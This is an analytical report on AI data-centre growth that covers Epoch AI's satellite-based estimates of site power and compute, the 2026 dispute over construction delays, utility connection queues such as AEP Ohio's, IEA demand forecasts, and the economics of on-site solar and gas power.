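The researchers usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or permits, then confirm it with satellite images. A large AI data centre has cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, available about every three days, show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. To count fans, they need commercial images in which each pixel spans 30 centimetres or less.

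A statistical model then estimates each unit's cooling capacity from its size and its fans. Epoch AI fitted the model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It converts the result into IT power with this formula:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To get facility power, Epoch AI multiplies the result by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power. It assumes a PUE at full load of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better information. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW using the industry's usual conversion.

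Epoch AI converts power to compute by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the processors, memory and networking around it. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is an unusually easy case because its builder, Crusoe, disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and have about 103 MW of IT power, or 2,060 watts per chip. Each chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the eight buildings have about a million H100-equivalents in total.

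Most owners don't disclose which chips they use. In those cases, Epoch AI assumes that a new building contains whatever chips its owner was buying about three months earlier. For example, it assumes that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mixture of two generations of TPU.

Permits help when satellite images are ambiguous. Diesel generators need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and size, and companies often install enough of them to run the whole site. Applications to build gas turbines may include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. For Abilene, Epoch AI estimated each building's facility power at 147 MW after comparing six sources of evidence, which gave figures between 139 and 190 MW.

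### How far off the estimates can be

According to product specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how its owner runs it. The errors were smaller where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare, with the model's figure falling between 77 and 118 per cent of that estimate. But Epoch AI had tuned the model with some of the same data, so it may do worse on new sites. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 1,000 MW, that is a range of about 710 to 1,400 MW.

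Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them. At the largest sites, backup generators increasingly cover only part of the load, so generator permits have become a less reliable guide to total power.

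Compute estimates can also be wrong because they assume the wrong chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Rubin chips to provide about 2.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power in the first five buildings of OpenAI's next Texas campus, compared with 1.2 million for the Blackwell chips in Abilene. If Epoch AI assumed Rubin chips in a building that contained Blackwells, it would overstate the compute by almost 80 per cent, even if its power estimate were exactly right.

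Timing is also hard to judge, because a finished building looks about the same whether or not its computers are running. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of Abilene's buildings were working, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now dates the third and fourth buildings to late May, and notes that fewer cars were parked beside them in March than beside the first two. That date may still be too early, since Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reported in June, from a recent Crusoe press release, that the third and fourth buildings were not yet online.

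### The largest sites

Epoch AI's database now lists 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, up from 96 sites with 15.1 GW in late November. The database began with 13 sites in November 2025, and much of its growth comes from finding data centres rather than from new construction. It now covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. If the chips it misses use as much power per unit of compute as those it covers, the world has about 34 GW of AI IT power, with a range of 20 to 52 GW based on that interval.

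Four American sites have the most IT power:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 0.8 million |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceX | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1.2 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1.2 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1.2 million |

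New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the most power but ranks third in compute. The fifth-largest site by power, in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, has 473 MW.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months (about 2.3 times a year), and the record for compute every seven months (about 3.3 times a year). The compute rate is close to the threefold annual growth that Amodei of Anthropic described, but his figure is for power across the whole industry. The largest site can also grow faster than the industry if companies concentrate their chips in fewer places.

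### From cleared land to a gigawatt

Epoch AI measures construction time from when it can see builders clearing land, or when permits show that work has begun, to when the whole facility has at least 1 GW of power, even if the campus is unfinished. Satellite images don't show when the computers start up, so Epoch AI normally assumes this happens 150 days after a roof is complete, or later if cooling and power equipment are still missing.

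In November 2025, Epoch AI gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for building a gigawatt data centre, but this included forecasts such as xAI's plan to build Colossus 2 in 12 months. By July 2026 the median was 2 to 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. Abilene fits that median. Crusoe began clearing the land at the end of May 2024, and at 147 MW a building, the campus needed seven buildings to pass a gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around 1 November 2026, 29 months after clearing began.

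Epoch AI's forecasts have proved somewhat optimistic. In November 2025 it predicted that five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. New Carlisle, due in January, reached 1 GW in March, according to Cleanview. Abilene, due in July, took until about November. Colossus 2 has also passed 1 GW. But Fairwater Atlanta, which Epoch AI expected to be borderline in March, would have at most 890 MW at the highest PUE Epoch AI normally assumes. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, due in May, isn't among the five largest sites, so if Epoch AI still counts it as one site, it is well short of 1 GW.

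### The dispute over delays in 2026

The argument over delays began in February, when the data company Sightline Climate predicted that 30 to 50 per cent of the data-centre projects due to open in 2026 would be late. Latitude Media, which reported the forecast, said the causes were shortages of power and equipment and opposition from neighbours. Sightline had tracked 777 projects of more than 50 MW announced since January 2024, and 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity worldwide, were due to open in 2026. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26 per cent had slipped into 2026.

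Sightline's warning was a forecast based on developers' announced opening dates. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), as much as 11 GW of the year's capacity showed no sign of construction, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months. If all of those projects took that long, 69 per cent of the year's capacity would be late. Sightline must have allowed for some faster building, or for work it had not detected.

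SynMax, which uses satellite images to track energy and shipping, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It judged that almost 40 per cent of US projects due in 2026 were likely to be more than three months late. It looked for visible milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then checked them against permits, public statements and interviews. The *Financial Times* reported the work on 16 April, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Construction executives told the newspaper that sites were short of electricians and pipe fitters.

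In its June post *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), SynMax said it judged whether projects were late by comparing progress on the ground with the date in a company's earnings guidance or the date tracked by SynMax's partner IIR Energy. Some projects were ahead of those dates. But SynMax found that developers had put off about 4.5 GW to late 2027, and that builders at many projects due then had not cleared the land as far ahead of the due date as they had for projects due in late 2025. SynMax thought Microsoft had the most aggressive timetable of the companies it followed. Four months later, late deliveries made Microsoft lower its spending forecast.

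The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the claim that half of the US data-centre capacity due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. The claim had spread from an April Bloomberg article, which used Sightline's figures of about 12 GW due in the United States and 5 GW under construction. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) replied that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. They argued that Sightline had missed much of the actual construction and had counted projects that were never likely to open in 2026.

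Some of their examples are persuasive. A company called Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW "Data City" in Texas, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images showed no work there. Cloudburst, another Texas developer, promised 50 MW in 2026 at a site planned for 1.2 GW, and some trackers recorded the whole 1.2 GW as due that year. If the project slips, those trackers will report 1.2 GW of delayed capacity, 24 times what the developer had promised for 2026. SemiAnalysis regards a project as reasonably secure only if it has at least two of land, a source of power and approved permits. Speculative developers often have none of these, and often request grid connections that they may never use.

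SemiAnalysis also pointed out that its forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 per cent in six months. Its forecast for data centres that other companies build and lease out had changed by less than 5 per cent. This shows that the cancelled projects had never been in its forecast. The forecast could still be wrong, since a forecaster who overlooks delays would also have no reason to change it.

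| | Sightline Climate | SynMax | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 140 projects worldwide due in 2026 | US projects due in 2026 | North American projects it considers credible |
| What counts as a delay | slipping out of the announced year | more than three months late | a change in its own forecast |
| Baseline date | the developer's announced date | company guidance or IIR Energy's date | its forecast six months earlier |
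| Result | 30–50% late | almost 40% late | capacity changed by about 1% to under 5% |

The three results could all be correct, because Sightline and SynMax counted projects that would miss their dates, while SemiAnalysis estimated how much capacity would open. Even Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations, so the headlines about cancelled data centres went well beyond its findings.

The firms also had commercial reasons to disagree. SynMax sells satellite data and drone flights to investors who want to learn of delays before others do, so it benefits from alarm about delays. SemiAnalysis sells a rival forecast to technology companies, equipment makers and investors, and in its article it dismisses competing estimates as "vibe-coded", meaning assembled with AI and not checked enough.

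SemiAnalysis accepts that funded projects also run late. The developer DataOne planned to give the neocloud Nebius 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of 2025. That September, one of its executives said the first 50 MW was almost ready, but a picture from mid-December showed workers still installing half of the cooling units. SemiAnalysis thinks DataOne finished that first building in January or February, which was still quick by industry standards.

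### What happened at the Texas sites

The *Financial Times* report named two of OpenAI's Texas projects, in Shackelford County and Milam County, and all the companies involved denied that the projects were late. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, OpenAI said its buildout was "on schedule", Oracle said every data centre it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time", and SB Energy said its Milam site was "on pace to be one of the fastest data centers of its kind".

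**Shackelford County.** Vantage Data Centers, the developer, said in August 2025 that it would deliver the first of ten buildings in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware gave that date for the entire 1.4 GW campus, which made the project look much further behind than it was. SynMax saw six cleared plots in early April, with signs of building work on only one. Epoch AI's image of 14 April showed steel frames for three buildings and a partly finished roof on one. SynMax said Vantage might finish one building by the end of the year, but thought 2027 was more realistic.

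A state filing supports SynMax. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026), registered in June, gives 15 February 2027 as the completion date for a building there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* lists no building that will be finished earlier. Epoch AI allows another six months for installing and testing equipment, so it expects the first computers to be fully working in August 2027 and all ten buildings in November 2028.

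The site was still under construction in November 2026. Thomas (2026), in Cleanview's newsletter, describes an image from 18 October that shows the work far advanced. The day before he wrote, the campus's power supplier had received a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW. Its earlier permit, for 709 MW, covered less than half of what the campus needs.

**Milam County.** OpenAI chose SB Energy to build this 1.2 GW site, pv magazine USA (2026) reported in January. A state filing of 15 April gave 15 October 2026 as the completion date for the first building, which has four data halls. By 23 March, that building already had a steel frame and part of a roof. SynMax saw slow progress because only one building was visible in the spring, but no other building had an October completion date.

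Epoch AI last updated its Milam entry in July. The entry listed nothing as running and its newest image was from March, so it doesn't show whether SB Energy met the October date. Cleanview lists the first building at 300 MW and expects it to start operating in 2027. Epoch AI expects the whole campus to be complete by the end of 2028. In 2025, OpenAI said Milam and a smaller site in Ohio could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027.

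**Abilene**, the oldest Stargate site, is the furthest along. Crusoe's permits gave March 2026 as the completion date for the third and fourth buildings, which were at least two months late. On 10 September Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to OpenAI. Oracle had given no date for the last two, and Epoch AI estimated 1 November by extrapolating from how long an earlier building took.

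### Who was nearer the truth?

At Shackelford, SynMax was closer to the truth than the companies were. If Vantage keeps to the date in the filing, it will hand over its first building about six weeks after the end of the promised period, which is less than the three months in SynMax's definition. The delay is more than seven months if measured by when the computers start working. OpenAI and Oracle could have been telling the truth when they said "on schedule" if they meant a private timetable they had already revised, but a reader in April would have assumed they meant the public one.

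There was another reason to doubt Oracle's claim about every data centre it was developing. Its New Mexico campus for OpenAI needs a new gas pipeline, and on 20 March the state had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. On 13 April staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate pipelines, protested that the application lacked a required clearance. In June Oracle still told investors that it would deliver capacity there in the first half of 2027. By then SemiAnalysis had moved its forecast to 2029. A satellite image from 22 June showed a great deal of construction but no finished roofs, and Epoch AI projected completion in 2028. Images alone would not have revealed that the campus lacked a gas supply.

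SemiAnalysis has the better argument about the national total. Projects without land, power or customers should never have counted as 2026 capacity, so their failure is weak evidence of how much compute will open. But results have not yet proved SemiAnalysis right. The year isn't over, and Microsoft's late deliveries show that capacity with a paying customer has been delayed too. At the OpenAI sites whose outcome is known, delays have lasted months, and the only cancellation was of Abilene's planned expansion, which Microsoft took over.

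A delay of a few months matters more in a fast-growing industry than elsewhere. If capacity triples every year and every project slips by six months, the industry has 42 per cent less capacity on any given date than it planned (1 − 1/√3), though it still reaches each planned level half a year later. That half-year is expensive for a company such as Anthropic that has to rent extra chips at short notice, but a forecast for 2030 would need only a modest change.

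### What a picture cannot show

Satellite images show roofs and fans, but they don't show what chips are inside a building, how many there are or who is using them. SynMax reports that Google is renting 110,000 GPUs at SpaceX's Colossus 2 until June 2029, which isn't visible from above. The images also don't show whether a company is training a model, serving customers or leaving chips idle. Abilene, for example, went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of power and cooling problems, according to a report by The Information that Cleanview cites.

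According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, satellite images are better suited to following construction than to monitoring a finished site. The developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structure was complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. Once a site is running, there is little left to see apart from parked cars. Clouds can hide a site for weeks, a recent high-resolution image can cost thousands of dollars, and small data centres in ordinary buildings may go unnoticed.

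Heat-sensing cameras could show that a building is drawing power, since working computers warm the air around their cooling units, but not what its owner is using the power for. SynMax flies drones with thermal cameras over one or two sites a week at its subscribers' request. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across.

The method is also mostly limited to the next two or three years, because Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only if construction has begun and it has a significant chance of being completed. Construction has not begun on many of the sites that companies expect to need in 2030, though some of those companies have already requested the electricity.

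## What electricity requests and energy forecasts show

A company that wants to open a large data centre in 2030 may have to request the electricity today, because connecting to the grid often takes longer than constructing the buildings. In several American metropolitan areas the wait has reached 7 to 10 years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues of SemiAnalysis. Power requests can therefore indicate construction further in the future than satellite images can. But requests cost very little to make, and developers will never build most of the data centres they have asked utilities to supply.

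### From request to connection

Procedures differ between utilities. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* gives the one used by a company that serves much of central and southern Ohio. It applies to new data centres of 25 MW or more:

1. The developer submits a request that names a site, the final load and how quickly the load will grow. It must own or lease the site, or have an option on it.
2. Within 45 days it pays for a study, at a price of $10,000 to $100,000 depending on the load.
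3. The utility works out whether its lines and substations can carry the load. This takes about 45 days, or 60 if the regional grid needs upgrades, and projects that depend on the same upgrade go into one group.
4. The utility offers two contracts, and the developer has 60 days to sign. Under the letter of agreement, a developer that cancels, or delays by more than a year, repays the full cost of the connection. The electric service agreement sets minimum payments for power.
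5. The utility adds the load to the forecast it sends to PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, which plans any new transmission lines.
6. When the lines are ready, the utility switches on the power and the service contract begins.

AEP Ohio took about seven months to complete the studies and contracts in its first round. Construction takes years, partly because large electrical equipment is scarce. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that major manufacturers such as GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy have sold three to four years' output of their main products in advance.

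### One data centre, several requests

Developers have reason to apply for power in several places until they have to sign a contract. Hyperscalers routinely hold land in more than one location and build where they can get power and permits. Landowners with no customer apply too, because land with a grid connection sells for more. If a hyperscaler wants one 1 GW campus and invites three developers to compete for it, and each developer applies at two sites, utilities would receive 6 GW of requests for 1 GW of demand, and none of them would know about the other five applications.

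A large-load queue lists big users' requests for electricity. SemiAnalysis put the total for the United States at over half a terawatt (500 GW) in December 2025 and over a terawatt by June 2026. American data centres used a little more than 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, or 4.8 per cent of the country's electricity, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026). That is an average of about 23 GW, so the queue is more than 40 times their average draw. It is also about three quarters of the country's generating capacity of roughly 1,300 GW. Building enough AI data centres to fill the queue, at Epoch AI's typical $30 billion per gigawatt, would cost $30 trillion, about as much as the American economy produces in a year.

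The queue in Texas is even larger relative to its grid. In April 2026 the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests, over 87 per cent of them from data centres, although demand in Texas had never much exceeded 85 GW. SemiAnalysis classes 311 GW of the data-centre requests as "phantom", which leaves about 46 GW, or 13 per cent of them. Crosier and colleagues cite a count of roughly 100 GW of planned data-centre capacity in Texas, equal to 28 per cent of the data-centre requests. The excess is smaller in Britain, where 140 proposed data centres would need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

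### What happened when AEP Ohio asked for commitments

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in 2023 because requests exceeded its grid's capacity. In July 2025 the state regulator, PUCO (2025), approved a tariff with much stricter terms and ordered the utility to start connecting data centres again. This was close to a natural experiment, because the utility had a list of requests from before the change and could count how many remained afterwards.

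AEP Ohio's list of data-centre requests began at more than 30 GW. Developers paid for studies of 13,023 MW at 36 sites, and by February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. The widely reported fall from 30 GW to 13 GW therefore leaves out the later drop to signed contracts, which cover about 19 per cent of the original total.

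Under those contracts, a customer must eventually pay for at least 85 per cent of its contracted capacity every month, even if it uses nothing. The previous minimum was 65 per cent, according to the law firm Vorys. The contracts run for eight years after a ramp-up period of up to four years. A customer can leave early only five years or more after the ramp-up ends, and must then pay three more years of minimum charges. Unless it has both a strong credit rating and a lot of cash, it must also provide a guarantee or collateral for half of the contract's total minimum charges.

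The first stage gives better evidence of speculation than the second. A study for a 100 MW site cost $100,000, about 0.003 per cent of the $3 billion typical cost of such a data centre. Developers requesting 17 GW either would not pay that or could not show that they controlled a site. A few may have been serious customers who left because they disliked the contract terms, which they could read in advance. The withdrawal of 7.4 GW at the second stage is harder to interpret. Some of those developers had no tenant, but others may have taken a real project to a utility with easier terms.

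Critics dispute the initial 30 GW figure. The president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members also pay for the grid, said it had been a "speculative claim to the media" and never a planning forecast, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). If so, the tariff reduced a publicized figure more than a forecast. In *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026), the association added that PUCO's staff had found that AEP Ohio counted some projected data-centre demand more than once in a filing about transmission charges, and that the utility had accepted corrected numbers. The association was challenging the tariff in court, but the finding came from the regulator's staff.

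Ohio's 19 per cent is probably too low to apply to the national queue, where it would leave about 190 GW. It excludes the most serious Ohio developers, who had signed contracts for 12,219 MW before the tariff took effect. Including those contracts in both the starting and remaining totals raises the survival rate to 42 per cent (17,861 MW out of about 42,200 MW). Ohio's queue had also been growing for two years while nobody could connect, so it may have contained more abandoned projects than most.

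Stricter rules for electricity requests do not always reduce the total requested. Texas now requires large electricity users to prove they control their site, pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and agree to cut consumption in emergencies. SemiAnalysis says that speculative filings slowed as a result. Yet at AEP Texas, a sister company of AEP Ohio, large loads that comply with the new law and have letters of agreement rose from 13 GW to 36 GW within months, according to Utility Dive. AEP's finance chief said more than half of its Texas load came from hyperscalers. Some of it may have moved from Ohio, though nobody has traced the individual projects.

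Even after filtering, the demand is very large. AEP Ohio expects its 17.9 GW of contracted data centres to come online by 2035, and all its customers together have never used more than about 10.5 GW at once.

### What the IEA expects by 2030

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes widely used energy statistics, forecasts data-centre demand without starting from queues of electricity requests. Its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projected that the world's data centres would use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). They used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). Their share of the world's electricity would rise from 1.7 to 3 per cent, based on the totals in Down To Earth's *Global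 electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

The projection comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which takes account of policies that governments have adopted or formally proposed. It implies growth of about 16 per cent a year, slightly below 2025's 17 per cent. The industry plans to grow much faster. Microsoft, for example, expects to double its capacity in two years, which is growth of 41 per cent a year.

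The IEA has barely changed its projection for 2030, even though spending has risen sharply. In April 2025 it projected 945 TWh, only 6 per cent less than it does now. The IEA explains in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely despite booming investment. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists those bottlenecks as slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, as well as shortages of memory and chip packaging, which are unrelated to electricity.

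The November outlook also compares the planned projects with the grids that would supply them. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, and that in some leading markets the planned data centres would need more power than total peak demand there today. Asianet Newsable names Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where plans far exceed what the grid can support. The IEA doesn't expect developers to complete all the planned projects.

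The IEA's scenarios for data-centre electricity use differ most after 2030. *Energy and AI* (2025) gave four cases for 2035, with a base case of about 1,200 TWh. The lowest was about 700 TWh, if AI adoption falls short of expectations, and the highest was about 1,700 TWh, if adoption grows rapidly and suppliers remove the bottlenecks. In 2026 the agency again said that the potential for higher demand lay mainly after 2030, once new factories for chips and power equipment had opened.

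### Why the forecasts disagree

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy funds, published the best-known American estimate in December 2024. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* put consumption at 176 TWh in 2023 and projected 325 to 580 TWh by 2028. Steady growth to the low end of that range would have meant about 225 TWh in 2025. Actual consumption was just over 200 TWh, which suggests that the country is near or slightly below the laboratory's low case, although growth could still speed up.

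ERCOT forecasts peak demand instead of yearly consumption. In 2025 it expected 33 GW of new demand in Texas from AI and cryptocurrency mining by 2031. Converting that into energy requires the load factor, which is a customer's average use divided by its own peak. In a filing to PJM, the utility group AEP, the parent of AEP Ohio, put data centres' load factors at more than 80 per cent on average. At 80 per cent, ERCOT's 33 GW would use about 230 TWh a year. In a separate filing, AEP (2025) told PJM that take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay whether or not they use the power, backed 77 per cent of its projects through 2030.

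The table also includes Amodei's estimate of 300 GW for the AI industry in 2029, converted by assuming that data centres use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average.

| Forecast | What it covers | Starting level | Forecast level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, November 2026 | all data centres, world | 485 TWh in 2025 | 1,000 TWh in 2030 | 16% |
| Lawrence Berkeley, December 2024 | all data centres, United States | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325–580 TWh in 2028 | 13–27% |
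| ERCOT, 2025 | new AI and cryptocurrency load, Texas | none | about 230 TWh in 2031 | not applicable |
| Amodei, February 2026 | AI data centres, world | 10–15 GW built in 2026 | 1,600–2,100 TWh in 2029 | 200% |

If ERCOT is right, Texas alone will add nearly half as much electricity consumption as the IEA expects the whole world to add (515 TWh). Amodei's figure for AI alone is at least 1.5 times the IEA's total for all data centres in the following year.

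Much of the spread between forecasts comes from the data they start with. The IEA and Lawrence Berkeley estimate how many servers manufacturers will ship and how much power each will use, so a shortage of chips lowers their forecasts. ERCOT and PJM rely on what utilities tell them about future customers. This means a project that has applied in both Texas and Ohio can be counted twice, which wouldn't happen in a count of servers. ERCOT discounts the utilities' submissions, but it has to guess by how much.

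Grid operators, like utilities, also risk more from a shortage than from idle equipment, so they tend to overestimate demand. The IEA faces no comparable penalty, but its lower forecast could prove as wrong as ERCOT's high one. A model's results can also reflect its assumptions. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) projected that six large technology companies would use 239 to 295 TWh by 2030 and described the result as consistent with the IEA's. But they assumed that the companies' sites would expand by 15, 25 or 35 per cent, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

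### Why companies build their own power plants

Developers that cannot wait for a grid connection can generate electricity on site, and most of the large projects that do so burn gas. WYSU (2026) reports that, under the Trump administration's plan, the Ohio campus SB Energy is building for OpenAI will run entirely on new gas plants. OpenAI's Shackelford campus is to run on gas engines. Gas plants run day and night and need little land. Solar panels and batteries take more space but avoid the wait for gas turbines, which Crosier and colleagues put at five to seven years.

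On-site power plants also face delays and regulation. Oracle first planned to power its New Mexico campus with two clusters of gas turbines. The application for one cluster said its 34 turbines would be whichever model was available to buy. The developer had promised to keep each cluster's nitrogen oxide emissions just under 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter rules apply, but state officials calculated that one cluster could emit 521 tons. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the application and proposed fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. The fuel cells also need gas, and the campus is still waiting for a pipeline.

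Companies can also pay to strengthen the public grid. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Meta is paying for power plants that the utility Entergy will use to supply it, and that Oracle is paying for batteries on the grid of DTE, a Michigan utility. Other companies buy or rent land from specialist firms that have already secured a grid connection.

### The cost of waiting

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, calculated whether it is worth paying more for electricity to start a data centre sooner. They modelled a data centre with 100,000 H100 GPUs and a peak load of about 131 MW at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. At each location, they compared the grid, an on-site gas plant with diesel backup, and two kinds of solar farm with batteries. One solar design uses ordinary alternating current (AC), while the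 other carries direct current (DC) from the panels to the chips, which reduces equipment and energy losses and lowers the cost by an average of 18 per cent. Each on-site system had to meet the full load in at least 99 per cent of hours.

On the price of electricity alone, the grid usually won. The researchers then added the value of the computing lost while a company waits for power:

Speed-adjusted cost = (building costs + running costs + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

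The analysis used a discount rate of 7 per cent a year for future costs and future electricity. It valued a lost GPU-hour at $2.40, the market rent for an H100, and assumed that solar takes two years to build, gas about four, and a grid connection 2.5 to 5 years depending on the state. Under these assumptions, DC solar was the cheapest option at 85 per cent of locations and the grid at the other 15 per cent. If developers could build gas plants in three years, solar was cheapest at 55 per cent of locations, gas at 35 per cent and the grid at 9 per cent.

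Keeping 100,000 GPUs idle for a year wastes 876 million GPU-hours, worth $2.1 billion. A data centre with that many GPUs would use about 0.9 TWh a year. In West Texas, solar power with DC wiring costs 27 cents a kilowatt-hour, against roughly 6 cents from the grid, so it would add about $190 million to the annual bill. Over 25 years, discounted at 7 per cent, that comes to $2.2 billion, about the same as the value of one lost year of computing. Solar is therefore worth the money if it saves appreciably more than a year. It does not save that much time in East Texas, where the researchers assume a three-year wait for the grid.

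The $2.40 hourly rent is the weakest part of the calculation. Rent has to cover the price of the chip, but a company still waiting for power can delay buying chips or install them elsewhere. At Epoch AI's $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power, owning and running an H100 costs about $1.23 an hour, so a company that delays the purchase gives up about $1.17 an hour in profit. Newkirk and colleagues found that solar and the grid break even at a median value of $1.61, so at $1.17 the grid would beat solar at more than half of the locations. The $1.17 is rough because Epoch AI's estimate reflects newer chips. Newkirk and colleagues argue that $2.40 is more likely too low for a leading developer, since its own use of a chip should be worth more than the rent. Anthropic's willingness to pay far above normal prices for short-term capacity supports their argument.

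The estimates of waiting time are uncertain too. The researchers lacked good data on large customers, so they used how long power plants had waited to join the grid, and a data centre's wait may be quite different. They also left out gas engines and fuel cells, which developers have chosen in Shackelford County and New Mexico. The 85 per cent figure gives every location on the map equal weight, even those unsuitable for a data centre.

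Land is also a problem for the largest campuses. In the model, each megawatt of panels takes up 4.17 acres. A 1 GW data centre that draws 800 MW on average would need about 3,200 MW of panels if they average a quarter of their rated power over the year. Those panels would cover around 13,000 acres, nearly the area of Manhattan, before any allowance for cloudy weeks. Gas power also gets cheaper per kilowatt-hour as plants get larger, while solar costs hardly change with size. This may be why companies building at that scale have mostly preferred gas, even though solar does better in the model.

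### A ceiling on growth, or an expense?

For a single rich buyer, electricity is mainly an expense. Paying 27 cents a kilowatt-hour instead of 6 would raise the yearly cost of a gigawatt of computing by only about a fifth. A company that turns away customers for lack of chips would probably accept that. Developers also look hard for alternatives when their first plan fails, as they did with the engines in Texas and the fuel cells in New Mexico.

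The industry as a whole has fewer ways around a power shortage than a single company does. A hyperscaler that outbids a rival for a turbine or a site with a grid connection gets power sooner but doesn't add to the supply. New supply has been slow to respond to high prices. Crosier and colleagues report that PJM raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by roughly 2 GW, largely because of data centres, but its July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new resources for that year. They argue that investors hold back because each new plant lowers the price that all their plants earn, and because the expected data centres may never arrive. Inflated connection queues can therefore contribute to a real shortage, since investors who distrust them may build too little.

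In one model of the Texas grid, data centres add 6 GW of demand a year, other demand grows by 3 per cent a year and nobody builds new supply. Wholesale prices rise from $30 to $60 a megawatt-hour in ten years. Data centres keep growing because the model assumes that they tolerate higher prices than other customers, who cut back. Unless regulators protect households and factories, an electricity shortage might therefore limit them before it limits AI.

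The evidence for the next two years is consistent with the view that power constraints raise costs and delay projects. Projects have slipped by months, or by years where a pipeline or permit is missing, but well-funded companies have kept adding capacity. The IEA's forecast also allows for about 60 GW of additional average load worldwide by 2030, enough for a large increase in computing. Amodei's path from 100 GW in 2028 to 300 GW in 2029, however, would require connecting 200 GW of AI data centres in a single year. American developers have recently added about 50 GW of generating capacity a year, most of it solar panels and batteries that cannot run at full power around the clock. Even the richest buyers could not close that gap by 2029 just by paying more.

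## What chip supply and compute models imply for growth to 2030

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, produces almost all of the leading AI accelerators. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the specialised memory in them. These four companies are now deciding how much to expand, and their decisions will limit what AI developers can buy in 2029 and 2030, however much money or electricity the developers have.

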